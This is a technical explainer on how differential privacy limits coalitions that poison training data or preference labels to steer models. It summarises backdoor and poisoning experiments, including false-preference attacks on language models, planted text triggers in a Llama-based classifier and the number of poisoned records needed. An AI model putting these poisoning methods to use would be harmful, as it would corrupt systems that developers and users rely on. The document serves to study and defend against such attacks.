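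The extra influence comes from the correction for noise. Suppose the company asks 10,000 people whether they prefer the answer that recommends the fund, and uses ε = 1. If nobody prefers it, 26.9% of the reports will still favour it, and if everybody does, 73.1% will. To estimate the true share, the company subtracts 26.9% from the reported share and divides by 46.2%. This multiplies the weight of every report by 2.16, so a report for the fund adds 1.58 votes to the estimate and a report against it subtracts 0.58.

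An honest opponent of the fund sends a randomised mix of yes and no reports, which count as zero votes on average. An opponent who lies but uses the randomiser contributes one vote on average, and one who skips it and reports yes directly contributes 1.58 votes. If 300 opponents lie through the randomiser, they raise the estimate by 3 percentage points, the same as in an ordinary poll, compared with 4.7 points if they skip it.

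A smaller ε requires a larger correction, so it makes skipping more effective.

| ε | Labels flipped | Typical error from the flipping | Shift from 300 lies | Shift from 300 people skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 1 point | 3 points | 4.7 points |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 2 points | 3 points | 7.6 points |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 10 points | 3 points | 31.5 points |

Cheu and colleagues proved that every local method in which people report once has a similar weakness. For 10,000 people at ε = 1, their theorem implies that no analysis can reliably distinguish an evenly divided population with 300 manipulators from an honest one in which 55.3% favour the fund. The weakness can grow with the number of options, d, because manipulators can distort the estimated distribution by roughly √d/ε times as much as they could by lying about their choices.

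*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) distinguishes labels corrupted before randomisation from labels corrupted afterwards. *SquareχPO* (2025) notes that in the central model of privacy, corruption can only happen before randomisation. A company that collects unrandomised labels and runs PrivDPO on its own servers therefore avoids the second kind of corruption, but its raters have to trust it with their answers. For companies that want to randomise labels on raters' devices, Cheu and colleagues suggest verifying the software on each device, or using cryptographic methods that reproduce a central guarantee without any one party seeing all the data.

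### How many false preferences change an ordinary model?

Published tests on non-private models use far more false preferences than most of these thresholds. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) added 200 false examples to a training set of 2,000 (10%). A model with seven billion parameters then chose the intended falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a company that checked only general ability would probably have missed the change. These results are an upper estimate of what users could do, because the researchers wrote the false examples directly into the data.

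Flipping existing labels seems to be less powerful. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) trained a simple model that scores answers from 384 fixed features of the text. They reversed 30% of the labels (48,000 of 160,000), which they call a severe stress test. When they reversed the labels with the greatest potential effect, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's choices and those of an honestly trained one was 0.155. By a standard inequality, this means the probability of any set of answers changed by at most 28 percentage points, averaged over prompts. With smaller shares of false labels, the defences they tested could distort the model more than the flips did.

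It is unclear whether a coalition needs a fixed number of false comparisons or a fixed share. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites a theoretical result that the number of false comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the dataset. The paper's own lower bound for flipped labels also suggests this, because each flip can change the total gradient by only a limited amount, and the gradient that the flips have to cancel is a sum over all the comparisons. Both results concern attackers who want to move the whole model to a chosen target. In the pretraining experiments with 250 documents, the attackers wanted one narrow behaviour, and a fixed number of documents was enough.

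If 200 false labels are enough to cause the change, randomised response could prevent it only at a small ε. At ε = 0.1, 200 false labels can raise a 1% probability to at most about 18%. At ε = 1, the bound allows a rise to nearly 100%. Neither figure applies to the examples Hillel and colleagues used, because they chose the prompts and answers as well as the labels.

### Ten thousand raters with twenty comparisons each

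Suppose the company from the opening example collects 20 comparisons from each of its 10,000 raters and trains with ε = 1 per comparison. The threshold size is 4 comparisons from the budget alone and 6 with randomised response, so one rater's 20 comparisons exceed both. Under randomised response, a single rater who lies in all 20 could raise a 1% probability to as much as 98%. The bound therefore can't rule out steering by one rater acting alone, let alone by a coalition.

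If the company instead guarantees ε = 1 per rater, the budget alone gives a threshold of 4 raters. With Gaussian noise and δ = 0.00001, the threshold is 9. The bound then rules out the change for up to 8 colluding raters, who make up 0.08% of the raters and control 160 comparisons. Ten raters could supply 200 false comparisons, the number in Hillel and colleagues' test, and a thousand could supply the same 10% share.

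Randomised response can also provide the per-rater guarantee, with a budget of 0.05 for each label. Because each label has its own noise, the bound would then cover about 108 colluding raters. But the company would have to flip 48.75% of the labels. On an evenly divided question, all 200,000 randomised labels would carry about as much information as 125 unrandomised ones. If raters could skip the randomiser, each of their reports would count as about 20 votes, so 108 raters could shift a tally of all the comparisons by 22 percentage points.

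## Why not set the budget low enough to restrain large groups?

A company with 10,000 raters could choose ε based on the largest coalition it wants to restrain. To prevent 100 colluders from raising the probability of an outcome from 1% to 50%, it needs a pure ε below about 0.039. For 1,000 colluders, ε must be below about 0.0039. A developer can set a budget this small, but it also limits how much the honest ratings can influence the model.

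Dwork and Roth want the guarantee to weaken as groups grow, so that replacing everyone in a survey can change the results. Their group privacy theorem also holds for k = n, where it compares any two datasets of n records. Suppose all 10,000 raters favour the fund in one dataset and all of them oppose it in the other. At ε = 0.0001, which is 1/n, the probability that the chatbot recommends the fund can differ by at most 46 percentage points. At ε = 0.00001, it can differ by at most 5 points. With an ε well below 1/n, the model hardly depends on the ratings, so the company gains almost nothing by collecting them.

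The budgets of 0.039 and 0.0039 are well above this limit, so they let the ratings have some influence. Their drawback is the noise they require.

### The average of 10,000 ratings

Suppose each rating is a number between 0 and 1, and the company publishes the average of n ratings. Changing one rating moves the average by at most 1/n, so Laplace noise with scale 1/(nε) makes the result ε-differentially private. The scale is also the average size of the error the noise adds.

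A coalition of k raters can move the average by up to k/n, whatever the value of ε. At k = 1/ε, this shift equals the noise scale. Lowering ε hides the shift in more noise but doesn't shrink it. If 100 of 10,000 raters replace a 0 with a 1, the published average will be 0.01 too high in expectation at any ε.

Decisions based on the average do become less predictable when noise is added. Suppose the company recommends the fund whenever the noisy average exceeds 0.5. In a close vote, 49.5% of raters favour the fund, and 100 opponents can raise the reported share to 50.5% by lying. In a clear vote, 60% favour the fund and nobody lies. The table shows the probability of a recommendation.

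| ε | Noise scale | Close vote, all honest | Close vote, 100 liars | Clear vote, all honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | almost 0% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 30% | 70% | 99.998% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 48% | 52% | 82% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 49.8% | 50.2% | 55% |

At ε = 0.01, the noise is about one percentage point, which most companies could tolerate in a single number. At ε = 0.001, the liars gain only 5 points, but the noise makes the company go against a 60% majority almost one time in five.

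### Many numbers at once

The company must add more noise when it estimates many numbers from the same people. If each of n people answers d yes/no questions, one person can change all d averages at once, so the Laplace noise on each average must have a scale of d/(nε). With 10,000 people, 100 questions and ε = 0.01, the scale is 1, as wide as the whole range of possible averages.

Gaussian noise grows more slowly, with √d. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) shows how this affects the number of records needed to estimate an average to a fixed overall accuracy when each record contains d numbers. That number grows with d^(3/2) for the simple Laplace method, but only roughly with d for the Gaussian method, as it would without privacy.

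Differentially private training adds noise to every parameter, and VaultGemma has a billion of them. Suppose Google had wanted to prevent anyone who controls about 1.27 million of its training sequences, or one in 10,000, from raising a probability from 1% to 50%. With the same batches and number of steps, the approximation μ ≈ kq√T/σ gives a noise multiplier σ of about 7,000, compared with the 0.614 that Google used. The noise in each step would be about 430 times as long as the longest possible average gradient, compared with about 4% of that length in the actual run. Averaging over all 100,000 steps would reduce the ratio to about 1.4, but only if every sequence's gradient pointed in the same direction throughout.

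### Training for groups of 8 to 64 records

Jiang and colleagues measured how much protecting groups degrades performance in much smaller models. They trained image classifiers on three standard datasets of 50,000 to 60,000 images each: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). They set the noise so that a guarantee of ε = 4 and δ = 0.00001 covered groups of 8 to 64 images. The largest group was about 0.1% of the data.

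With the older conversion from a one-record guarantee to a group guarantee, one of two CIFAR-10 models fell to about 10% accuracy for groups larger than about 32, no better than guessing among ten classes. Analyzing groups directly required less noise and gave considerably more accurate models for groups of 32 or more. For groups of up to 16, the two methods mostly gave similar accuracy.

The direct method still needs a lot of noise. For Jiang and colleagues' MNIST network, which has 33,066 parameters, the same approximation gives a σ of about 77 for a group of 64, compared with about 1.4 for a single record. The noise vector added at each step is then almost five times as long as the longest possible sum of the roughly 3,000 gradients in a batch. Jiang and colleagues also calculated the least noise that any analysis could justify, and concluded that it must grow in proportion to the group's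 size. They suggest looking for a weaker definition of group privacy that would reduce accuracy less.

Even this much noise gives limited protection against steering. The bound computed from ε and δ alone still allows 64 added images to raise a probability from 1% to 55%. If the curve is close to Gaussian, they can raise it to at most about 8%.

### How much can a private procedure learn?

A better algorithm might need less noise, but packing lower bounds limit how far any algorithm can reduce it. Dwork and Roth give a simple packing bound, using a method they credit to Hardt and Talwar.

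Suppose that all n raters give identical answers to d yes/no questions, and that the company wants a procedure that reports all d answers correctly at least half the time. There are 2^d possible answer sheets. If the raters hold answer sheet v, the procedure reports v with probability at least 1/2, so the other sheets share a probability of at most 1/2. At least one of them, w, therefore has a probability of at most 2^(−d). If the raters held w instead, the procedure would have to report w with probability at least 1/2. Changing all n records turns the first dataset into the second, so group privacy requires

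1/2 ≤ e^(nε) × 2^(−d), which gives n ≥ (d − 1) × ln(2)/ε.

At ε = 0.01, a procedure needs at least 69,000 raters to report the answers to 1,000 questions, even though a single rater could have supplied them all.

We can restate this limit in terms of coalitions. To rule out a rise from 1% to 50% by a coalition with a share s of the records, the company needs an ε below about 3.9/(sn). Substituting this into the packing bound gives

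d < 1 + 5.6/s.

A company that wants this protection against 1% of its raters can learn the answers to at most about 565 questions. For protection against 10%, the limit is 57. These limits don't depend on the number of raters, so collecting more ratings doesn't help if the coalition grows in proportion.

The limits are looser for Gaussian noise. Bun and Steinke proved that the output of a procedure with parameter ρ contains at most ρn² units of information about the data, where one yes/no answer takes ln(2) ≈ 0.69 units. The same substitution gives d < 3.9/s², or about 39,000 answers for a coalition of 1% and 390 for a coalition of 10%. Those numbers might be plenty for adjusting a chatbot's tone but are very small for teaching it a language. Real raters also disagree with each other, which makes their answers harder to learn, and these limits don't account for that.

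Some procedures with a positive δ learn more than packing bounds allow. Bun and Steinke give the example of estimating how often each item on a long list occurs. The number of records needed must grow with the length of the list under their definition, though very slowly, but need not grow at all under an (ε, δ) guarantee. The packing argument fails for these procedures because it relies on a guarantee that covers a group of all n records, and an (ε, δ) guarantee can become vacuous for groups larger than a dozen or so. This doesn't help a developer who wants to restrain large groups, since these procedures learn more only by giving up the guarantee that would restrain such groups.

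### Reliable procedures tolerate more false records

Group privacy protects a result better if the procedure was very unlikely to get it wrong in the first place. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, turned this into a general theorem. Call some outputs acceptable and the rest failures, and let β be the probability of failure on honest data. Changing one record at a time, as in the proof of group privacy, shows that after k changes the probability of failure is at most

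e^(kε) × (β + kδ).

With δ = 0, this bound stays below 1 until k reaches ln(1/β)/ε. The calculation is the same as for threshold sizes, but here failure means that the coalition achieves its goal. At ε = 0.1, a procedure that fails 1% of the time has some protection against up to 46 false records, and one that fails one time in a million has some protection against up to 138.

Protecting against a fixed share of the data requires extreme reliability. To tolerate 1,000 false ratings out of 10,000 at ε = 0.1, a procedure must fail with probability below about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and this limit shrinks exponentially as the dataset grows. Programmers usually make a random procedure more reliable by running it several times, but Georgiev and Hopkins point out that each repetition leaks more private information.

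A vote with a large margin can be this reliable. In the clear vote above, 6,000 raters favour the fund and the threshold is 5,000. At ε = 0.1, the vote fails with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If 1,000 supporters falsely vote against the fund, that probability rises to 50%, the most the formula allows. At ε = 0.01, the formula also reaches 50% at 1,000 false votes, but the vote fails about once in 44,000 runs when everyone is honest. The margin protects the result at both budgets, and lowering ε only makes honest votes less reliable.

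Not every procedure can reach such low failure rates with a realistic amount of data. Georgiev and Hopkins compare several private methods for estimating a long list of averages, of which all but r are zero. Their fastest method needs a number of records proportional to r² × ln(1/β), so the share of false records it is guaranteed to tolerate shrinks as r grows. A slower method needs a number proportional to r² + ln(1/β). Once ln(1/β) is as large as r², lowering the failure rate further requires few extra records for each additional false record tolerated, and the method can tolerate a share that doesn't shrink with r. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) uses the same theorem to prove limits on what fast private algorithms can achieve.

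### From robust statistics back to privacy

*From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) showed how to turn any robust statistical method, meaning one that stays accurate when some of the data are false, into a private one. The procedure scores each possible answer by the smallest number of records someone would have to change for the robust method to give that answer. It then picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε × score/2), so answers that would take many false records to produce are unlikely. Changing one record changes each score by at most 1, which makes the choice ε-differentially private.

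For estimates of a single number, they proved that the best possible error under ε-differential privacy is about the same as when someone corrupts 1/ε records, apart from a logarithmic factor. An ε of 0.1 therefore corresponds to tolerating roughly ten false records, whether the dataset has ten thousand records or ten million. For an estimate of d numbers, their conversion from robust to private estimation starts with a method that tolerates about d/ε false records. *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (2022), by Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, independently developed the same conversion and notes that the best robust method doesn't always yield the best private one.

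Researchers in robust statistics usually want to tolerate a fixed share of false data, such as 1%, and they can often do so with little loss of accuracy. For n samples of bell-shaped data, a share η of them false, the median stays within about 1/√n + η of the true average, ignoring constant factors, without any added noise. Kamath explains that a robust method has to work only when the honest data are well behaved, and that only its answer must stay close to the truth. Differential privacy has to hold for every dataset, and it requires the probabilities of all outcomes to stay close when one record changes.

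A procedure can also be designed to be both private and robust to collusion. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (Kamath, Majid and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating how common each of several answers is when every person supplies m answers. The method's privacy guarantee covers each person's whole contribution, and it tolerates a share η of people whose answers are all false, with an error of roughly η × √(ln(1/η)/m). If 1% of people collude and everyone supplies 20 answers, the error is about 0.005, ignoring a constant factor. A method that ignored who supplied which answers couldn't guarantee an error below about 0.01.

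This protection doesn't require a tiny ε, but it assumes that honest people's answers come from nearly the same distribution. If their distributions can differ by up to ω, the error bound grows in proportion to ω. In preference learning, ω could be large because some honest people may want very different things from the rest.

### Colluders and honest minorities

The group privacy bound depends only on how many records change, regardless of the reason. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 raters are blind and use software that reads the chatbot's answers aloud. They mark down answers that rely on complicated tables. At ε = 0.01, their ratings can multiply the probability that training produces a chatbot that avoids such tables by at most 2.72. The same limit applies to 100 friends of the fund, so a company can't use the bound to restrain one group without restraining the other.

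Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that private training reduced accuracy most for small groups. In one experiment, they cut the number of 8s in the MNIST training data from 5,851 to 500 and trained with ε = 6.23 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Private training lowered the share of 8s the model recognised from 97% to 77%, and the share of 2s from 99% to 98%. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) uses a measure from Esipova and colleagues that compares how much accuracy each group loses under private training. By this measure, the 8s lost 20 points and the 2s lost one.

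DP-SGD affects rare examples in two ways. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment, a batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so the model had few gradients from which to learn the digit. These gradients also tended to be long, because the model was still getting the 8s wrong, and clipping shortened them the most. Accuracy on 8s was still 93% with clipping alone, so most of the loss appeared only when they combined clipping with noise.

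Similar gaps appeared on other tasks. When the data contained 500 darker-skinned faces and 29,500 lighter-skinned ones, private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. It also reduced accuracy more for tweets in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of 61,000 examples. Group size didn't fully explain the gaps, since a species classifier still did well on reptiles despite having relatively few pictures of them.

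More data can reduce the loss. With ten times as many images, the same sampling rate and the same noise, each batch would contain ten times as many 8s, and their gradients would stand out more from the noise. However, a coalition that made up the same share of the data would benefit just as much. The larger dataset helps the minority because the bound allows a group with that share of the data more influence.

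Better pretraining could help the minority without helping the coalition. A model that already recognises 8s, or can write for people who use screen readers, has less to learn from the private data. But pretraining didn't remove the gap in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's 2019 face and species classifiers, which both started from models pretrained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. Current base models learn from far more data, so the loss may now be smaller for groups that the public data represent well. But the minority then depends on the pretraining data, which the privacy budget for fine-tuning doesn't protect from coalitions.

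A company could also repeat the minority's records to give them extra weight. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov warn that, without adjustment, DP-SGD's guarantee doesn't hold for repeated records, because each copy counts as a separate record. Colluders posing as members of the minority would get the same extra weight.

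## How large must a coalition be to steer a privately trained model in experiments?

The group privacy bound identifies coalitions that are too small to succeed, but it doesn't show that larger ones will. To find out how many false records it takes to steer a model in practice, researchers plant them in a training set, train one privately, and test whether it has learned the intended behaviour.

Experiments usually report a success rate, which is the share of test inputs on which the model does what the coalition wants. The group privacy bound also limits this rate, averaged over training runs. The average equals the probability that the model does what the coalition wants on a randomly chosen training run and test input, and the bound applies to that probability because testing a trained model is post-processing. If the bound rules out a rise in probability from 1% to 50%, it therefore rules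 out the same rise in the average success rate.

### Critical mass without privacy

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) models a coalition as a share α of the people whose data a company trains on. All members alter their records according to an agreed rule, so the company trains on a mixture of altered and ordinary records. The critical mass is the smallest α that achieves a given success rate.

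In the main strategy, each coalition member changes both the features and the label of a record. For example, applicants who plant a shared formatting tag in their résumés would also label those résumés with the skill they want.

The strategy works best if the signal is rare in ordinary data. Let ξ be the probability that an ordinary record already contains it. Among such records, let Δ be the largest gap between the probability of the likeliest label and that of the coalition's label. If the company learns the best possible classifier for the mixture, the success rate is at least

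1 − ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ.

If one résumé in 10,000 already contains the tag and Δ has its maximum value of 1, a coalition of 0.1% succeeds at least 90% of the time. In a dataset of 25,000 résumés, that coalition is 25 people.

Hardt and colleagues simulated a coalition trying to steer a model trained on about 25,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict which of ten IT skills each person had. The coalition inserted a rarely used dash after every 20 words of its résumés and changed the skill label. It succeeded consistently with well under 0.5% of the dataset, or fewer than 125 résumés. A coalition that could change only the text needed about 10% of the résumés with the target skill, or 250 to 1,250 depending on the skill. Even then, the model added the skill to its predictions but didn't reliably rank it first.

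### Critical mass with privacy

Solanki and colleagues repeated the test with private training, using the same résumés and three other datasets: MNIST's handwritten digits, CIFAR-10's photographs, and customer records from a bank's marketing campaign. In the images, the coalition either altered a small patch in one corner or adjusted every other pixel in every other row to form a grid. It then relabelled each altered MNIST image as an 8 and each altered CIFAR-10 image as a ship. In the bank records, it added a fixed amount to one feature and assigned every altered record to the same class.

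They tried six values of ε from 1 to 15, with δ = 0.00001, and trained three models for each combination of ε and coalition size. To measure success, they added the signal to every test record and counted how often the model gave the coalition's label. They defined critical mass as the smallest share of the training data that brought this rate close to 100%. This is a demanding standard, since a coalition that falls short of it may still get the label it wants on half of the inputs.

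A smaller ε required a larger critical mass on all four datasets and with both image patterns. The trend also held with other gradient clipping lengths and with a method that sets the clipping automatically.

The proved limits are tiny on this scale. About 10% of CIFAR-10's test images are ships, so an accurate model would give the coalition's label about 10% of the time anyway. At ε = 1, if the curve is Gaussian, the bound no longer rules out a rise from 10% to 99% at 14 changes, which is seven altered images because each counts as two changes. A critical mass of even 1% of the 50,000 training images would be 500 images, about seventy times as many.

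Private training also made the company's own model less accurate. The table shows test accuracy when Solanki and colleagues clipped gradients at the median gradient length. For the résumés, accuracy is the share of individual skill labels the model got right.

| Dataset | No privacy | ε = 15 | ε = 5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86% | 61% | 57% | 44% |
| MNIST | 100% | 97% | 97% | 95% |
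| Résumés | 96% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Bank marketing | 82% | 82% | 82% | 80% |

Solanki and colleagues conclude that firms can't use privacy to prevent significant influence without making their own models uncompetitive. This conclusion fits the CIFAR-10 results well, but ε = 1 lowered accuracy by only 5 points on MNIST and 2 points on the bank data. On the résumés, a company that had already accepted ε = 15 could move to ε = 1 with no further loss. The CIFAR-10 result also depends on the training settings. When they clipped gradients at the 25th percentile of gradient length instead of the median, accuracy at ε = 1 rose from 44% to 57%.

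### How much success can a coalition count on?

Solanki and colleagues also proved a theorem about a more powerful coalition, which sees the model at every training step and can submit new data in response. The coalition wants to move the model's parameters from their starting point θ₀ to a target θ*. It chooses data whose gradients cancel those of the honest records and add a push towards the target. After T steps, with probability at least 1 − β, the remaining distance from the target is at most

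(1 − ηB)^T × ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ + (σC/b) × Γ × (√d + √(2 ln(1/β))), where Γ = (1 − (1 − ηB)^T)/B.

The first term describes the coalition's pull. Here η is the learning rate and B is the strength of the pull, which grows with the coalition's share α and the clipping threshold C. Each step removes at least a fraction ηB of the remaining distance. If ηB is 0.02, at most about 13% of the distance remains after 100 steps and about 0.004% after 500.

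The second term is the penalty from noise. The noise in each average gradient has standard deviation σC/b, where b is the smallest batch size, and it affects all d parameters, which gives the factor √d. The factor Γ describes how noise from successive steps accumulates. It levels off at 1/B because a stronger pull corrects old noise faster.

In the long run, the distance is therefore at most about σC√d/(bB). This limit is proportional to the noise multiplier σ and inversely proportional to the coalition's share, so a coalition needs about twice the share to offset twice the noise. Raising C strengthens both the noise and the pull, and if the pull grows in proportion to C, the two effects cancel in the long run.

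The theorem gives a minimum level of success for a coalition of a given size, and the group privacy bound gives a maximum, but the two are far apart. The network that Solanki and colleagues trained on images has about 11 million parameters, so the factor √d is about 3,300. This factor appears because the coalition wants every parameter to match its target, but recommending a fund or recognising a dash may depend on far fewer directions. The proof also adds up the noise from different steps as if it always pointed the same way. Independent noise partly cancels, and accounting for this would make the long-run penalty about ten times smaller when ηB = 0.02.

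The guarantee also assumes that the coalition knows how the company clips gradients and can find suitable data at every point on the straight line from θ₀ to θ*. Noise pushes the model off that line, so the coalition would also need suitable data for nearby models. Raters who submit their answers once, before training, can't meet these requirements.

### Who benefits from a smaller ε?

Members of a coalition may want privacy for themselves, even though it weakens their influence. Solanki and colleagues describe this conflict with a simple cost model. For a company with data from N people, the cost is

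v_a/ε + N(e^ε − 1)E.

The first part is the value of the accuracy lost to noise, and the second is the cost of exposing people's data, where E is the most that exposure could harm one person. The coalition's cost is

v_m/ε + αN(e^ε − 1)E.

Here the first part is the effort of recruiting enough people to overcome the noise, and the second is the risk to the coalition's own members.

Each total is lowest at some intermediate ε. With 10,000 people and the constants Solanki and colleagues use as an illustration (v_a = 95, v_m = 350, E = 0.01 and α = 10%), the company's cost is lowest at ε ≈ 0.7 and the coalition's at ε ≈ 2.1. At ε = 5, both would prefer more privacy. The constants are arbitrary, so the model shows only that such a shared interest is possible.

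Recruitment is harder if people can benefit without joining. Hardt and colleagues suppose that joining has a cost c and that outsiders receive a fraction γ of members' benefit S(α). Joining is worthwhile only if S(α) exceeds c/(1 − γ). If c is 0.3 and outsiders get half the benefit, the coalition's success must pass 60% before people have a reason to join. Private training raises the coalition size needed to reach that threshold, so organisers have to persuade or pay more people before the coalition can sustain itself.

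Solanki and colleagues worry that companies could adopt differential privacy as a pretext for weakening legitimate collective action. They found no evidence that any company has done so, but they note that large technology firms have cited privacy to justify excluding competitors, and that privacy law has been used to withhold workplace data from workers' representatives. They also suggest that privacy could help organisers, because people may be more willing to take part if they believe that noise hides their participation.

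A company that wants to make its model harder for coalitions to steer wouldn't need a privacy budget ε small enough to guarantee anything about large groups. In the experiments, the critical mass (the coalition size needed to steer the model) rose even at values of ε for which the group privacy bound covers only a handful of records.

### The first attacks on private learners

In 2019, Ma and colleagues tested attacks on two older methods of private training, both designed for simple models. Objective perturbation adds a random term to the function that training minimises, and output perturbation adds noise to the parameters after normal training.

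Their attacker first selects k records to alter. It picks either the records whose alteration would initially help most or the records it changes most when allowed to alter all of them. It then adjusts the selected records by gradient descent, averaging over the noise the learner might draw.

In one test, the training set had 317 points in two dimensions, and the learner used ε = 0.1. The attacker tried to minimize half the expected squared distance between the learned parameters and a chosen target. This value was 3.43 after the attacker changed 10 points and 1.20 after the attacker changed all 317. The paper's group privacy bound would have allowed 317 changes to reduce the original value by a factor of about 60 trillion. Part of the gap arises because noise scatters the learned parameters, which keeps their average squared distance from any target well above zero wherever the attacker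 moves the centre of their distribution.

Another test used 1,598 red wines and ε = 1. The attacker wanted the model to give a high score to one of the worst wines. Altering 100 records, or 6.3% of the data, substantially reduced the model's expected error measured against that false score. The theorem doesn't rule out halving this error by altering one record, or cutting it to a hundredth by altering five.

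Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between their attacks and their theorem. The theorem uses only the privacy guarantee, so an analysis of the particular learner might give a tighter limit. Their attacks may also have been too weak.

### Planted behaviours

Later experiments mostly test backdoors, planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) added a small square to images from one class and relabelled them as another. For CIFAR-10, they started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned only its final layers. Without differential privacy, poisoning half of one class (2,500 images, or 5% of the dataset) made the model mislabel 98% of the test images from that class that carried the square.

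Private training stopped smaller attacks. When Razmi and colleagues poisoned 10% of the class, or 500 images, DP-SGD with ε = 2 kept the success rate at or below 1%. The model's accuracy on ordinary images was 88.7%, compared with 91.2% without privacy. With ε = 2, δ = 0.00001 and a Gaussian curve, the bound stops ruling out a rise in the success rate from 1% to 50% at three altered images, yet the attack failed with more than 150 times as many.

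The small loss of accuracy contrasts with Solanki and colleagues' results on the same photographs, where accuracy fell from 86% to 49% at ε = 2.5. Their network was pretrained on CIFAR-100, a much smaller collection than ImageNet. Better pretraining might let a company resist a coalition of 1% with little loss of accuracy.

Razmi and colleagues found that how well DP-SGD resisted the attack depended on the optimiser, learning rate and clipping threshold as well as ε. They suspect that with a low learning rate, a lot of noise and a small clipping threshold, the model could barely learn what ordinary images look like but still learned the square, because the square was conspicuous and identical each time. Noise may therefore harm honest learning more than a coalition's simple, repeated signal.

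They also tested methods that protect only labels. One of these, ALIBI, adds noise to the labels and then estimates the true ones during training. It kept the success rate of the 500-image attack at or below 1% with ε = 2 and reached 89.5% accuracy in less than half the training time of DP-SGD. The label guarantee doesn't limit the squares' effect, so ALIBI gave more protection in this test than it guarantees.

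When Razmi and colleagues poisoned half the class, the best defence was a version of PATE with no privacy guarantee. PATE trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the data, and the teachers vote on the labels that a "student" model will learn. PATE normally adds noise to the votes, but this version added none and discarded images on which too few teachers agreed. Splitting the data and requiring agreement can therefore restrain a coalition without differential privacy.

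Private training has also failed against larger attacks on language models. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) planted a text trigger in data for a classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B. DP-SGD gave no protection once they poisoned 3,367 records, about 5% of the SST-2 film-review dataset. They connect this to group privacy weakening as k grows, but that can't explain where protection ended, since the bound becomes vacuous at a few dozen records or fewer for the privacy budgets they used.

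All these defences require the coalition's data to go through the private procedure. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) tests federated learning in which each participant is supposed to clip gradients and add noise locally, with ε = 1 per record. Malicious participants planted a trigger in half of their own data. The attack succeeded almost 100% of the time when they skipped the privacy steps and the server had no other defence. It succeeded much less often when they followed those steps, although the noise may also make their contributions harder for other defences to detect.

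### Using false records to test the guarantee

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, turned the group privacy bound around. If k false records raise the probability of an outcome from p₀ to p₁ in an experiment, the bound requires

ε ≥ ln(p₁/p₀)/k.

Suppose eight false records raise the probability of some outcome from 3% to 60%. The ratio is 20, so ε must be at least 0.37, and no one can prove a smaller value by improving the analysis.

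In each audit, Jagielski and colleagues trained 500 models on honest data and 500 on data with k false records (k = 1, 2, 4 or 8), then chose an outcome that distinguished the two groups. They trained another 1,000 models to estimate that outcome's probability in each group, and allowed for sampling error so that each lower limit on ε holds with 99% confidence.

Ordinary backdoors with a patch in the corner of the image did poorly. On images of clothing, clipping kept the lower bound to 0.11 or less even without noise. Jagielski and colleagues therefore designed an attack that works despite clipping. It finds the direction in which the honest data vary least, creates a point in that direction, gives it the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and inserts k copies. Honest gradients vary little in this direction, so even a small shift is easy to detect.

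The table shows the highest lower limits found for a small network trained on 6,000 images of T-shirts and trousers. A network normally starts training with random parameters, but the experiments also included one that started with the same parameters every time.

| Proved ε | Measured, fixed start | Measured, usual random start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
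| 8 | 1.90 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 2.43 | 0.72 |
| No noise | 4.54 | 0.79 |

When training starts from fixed initial weights, the measured values of ε are four to eight times lower than the proved ones. Jagielski and colleagues note that earlier improvements in analysis had reduced the proved ε by a factor of more than 1,000, and conclude that similar gains are no longer possible. At a proved ε of 1, using ε alone, a coalition needs at least 4 records to raise the probability of an outcome from 1% to 50%. Since the true ε of this procedure is at least 0.15, no better proof could raise that minimum above 27.

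Much of the remaining gap may come from the measurement. An audit with 500 runs on each side can't detect the very rare outcomes that make ε large when the noise is Gaussian. We can estimate the result of a perfect attack from the training settings, using the approximation for μ from the VaultGemma calculation. At a proved ε of 4, μ is about 0.72 for one added record, and the same audit of a Gaussian mechanism would typically give a lower limit of about 0.9. Jagielski and colleagues measured 0.89. At a proved ε of 1, the estimate is 0.24 and they measured 0.15. With a fixed start, a few well-chosen records therefore had most of the influence that the Gaussian curve allows.

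### Why do other coalitions need so many more records?

If eight records can come close to the limit, loose privacy accounting can't be the main reason 500 poisoned images failed. The bound has to cover the worst possible records and the outcome most sensitive to them, but a coalition with a practical aim usually submits less extreme records and targets a less sensitive outcome.

The auditors could choose any outcome that revealed the false records, even a slight change in the model's output for one strange input, whereas a coalition wants a specific behaviour on many different inputs. For example, Razmi and colleagues' square had to override every other feature of each picture, including those that identified its true class.

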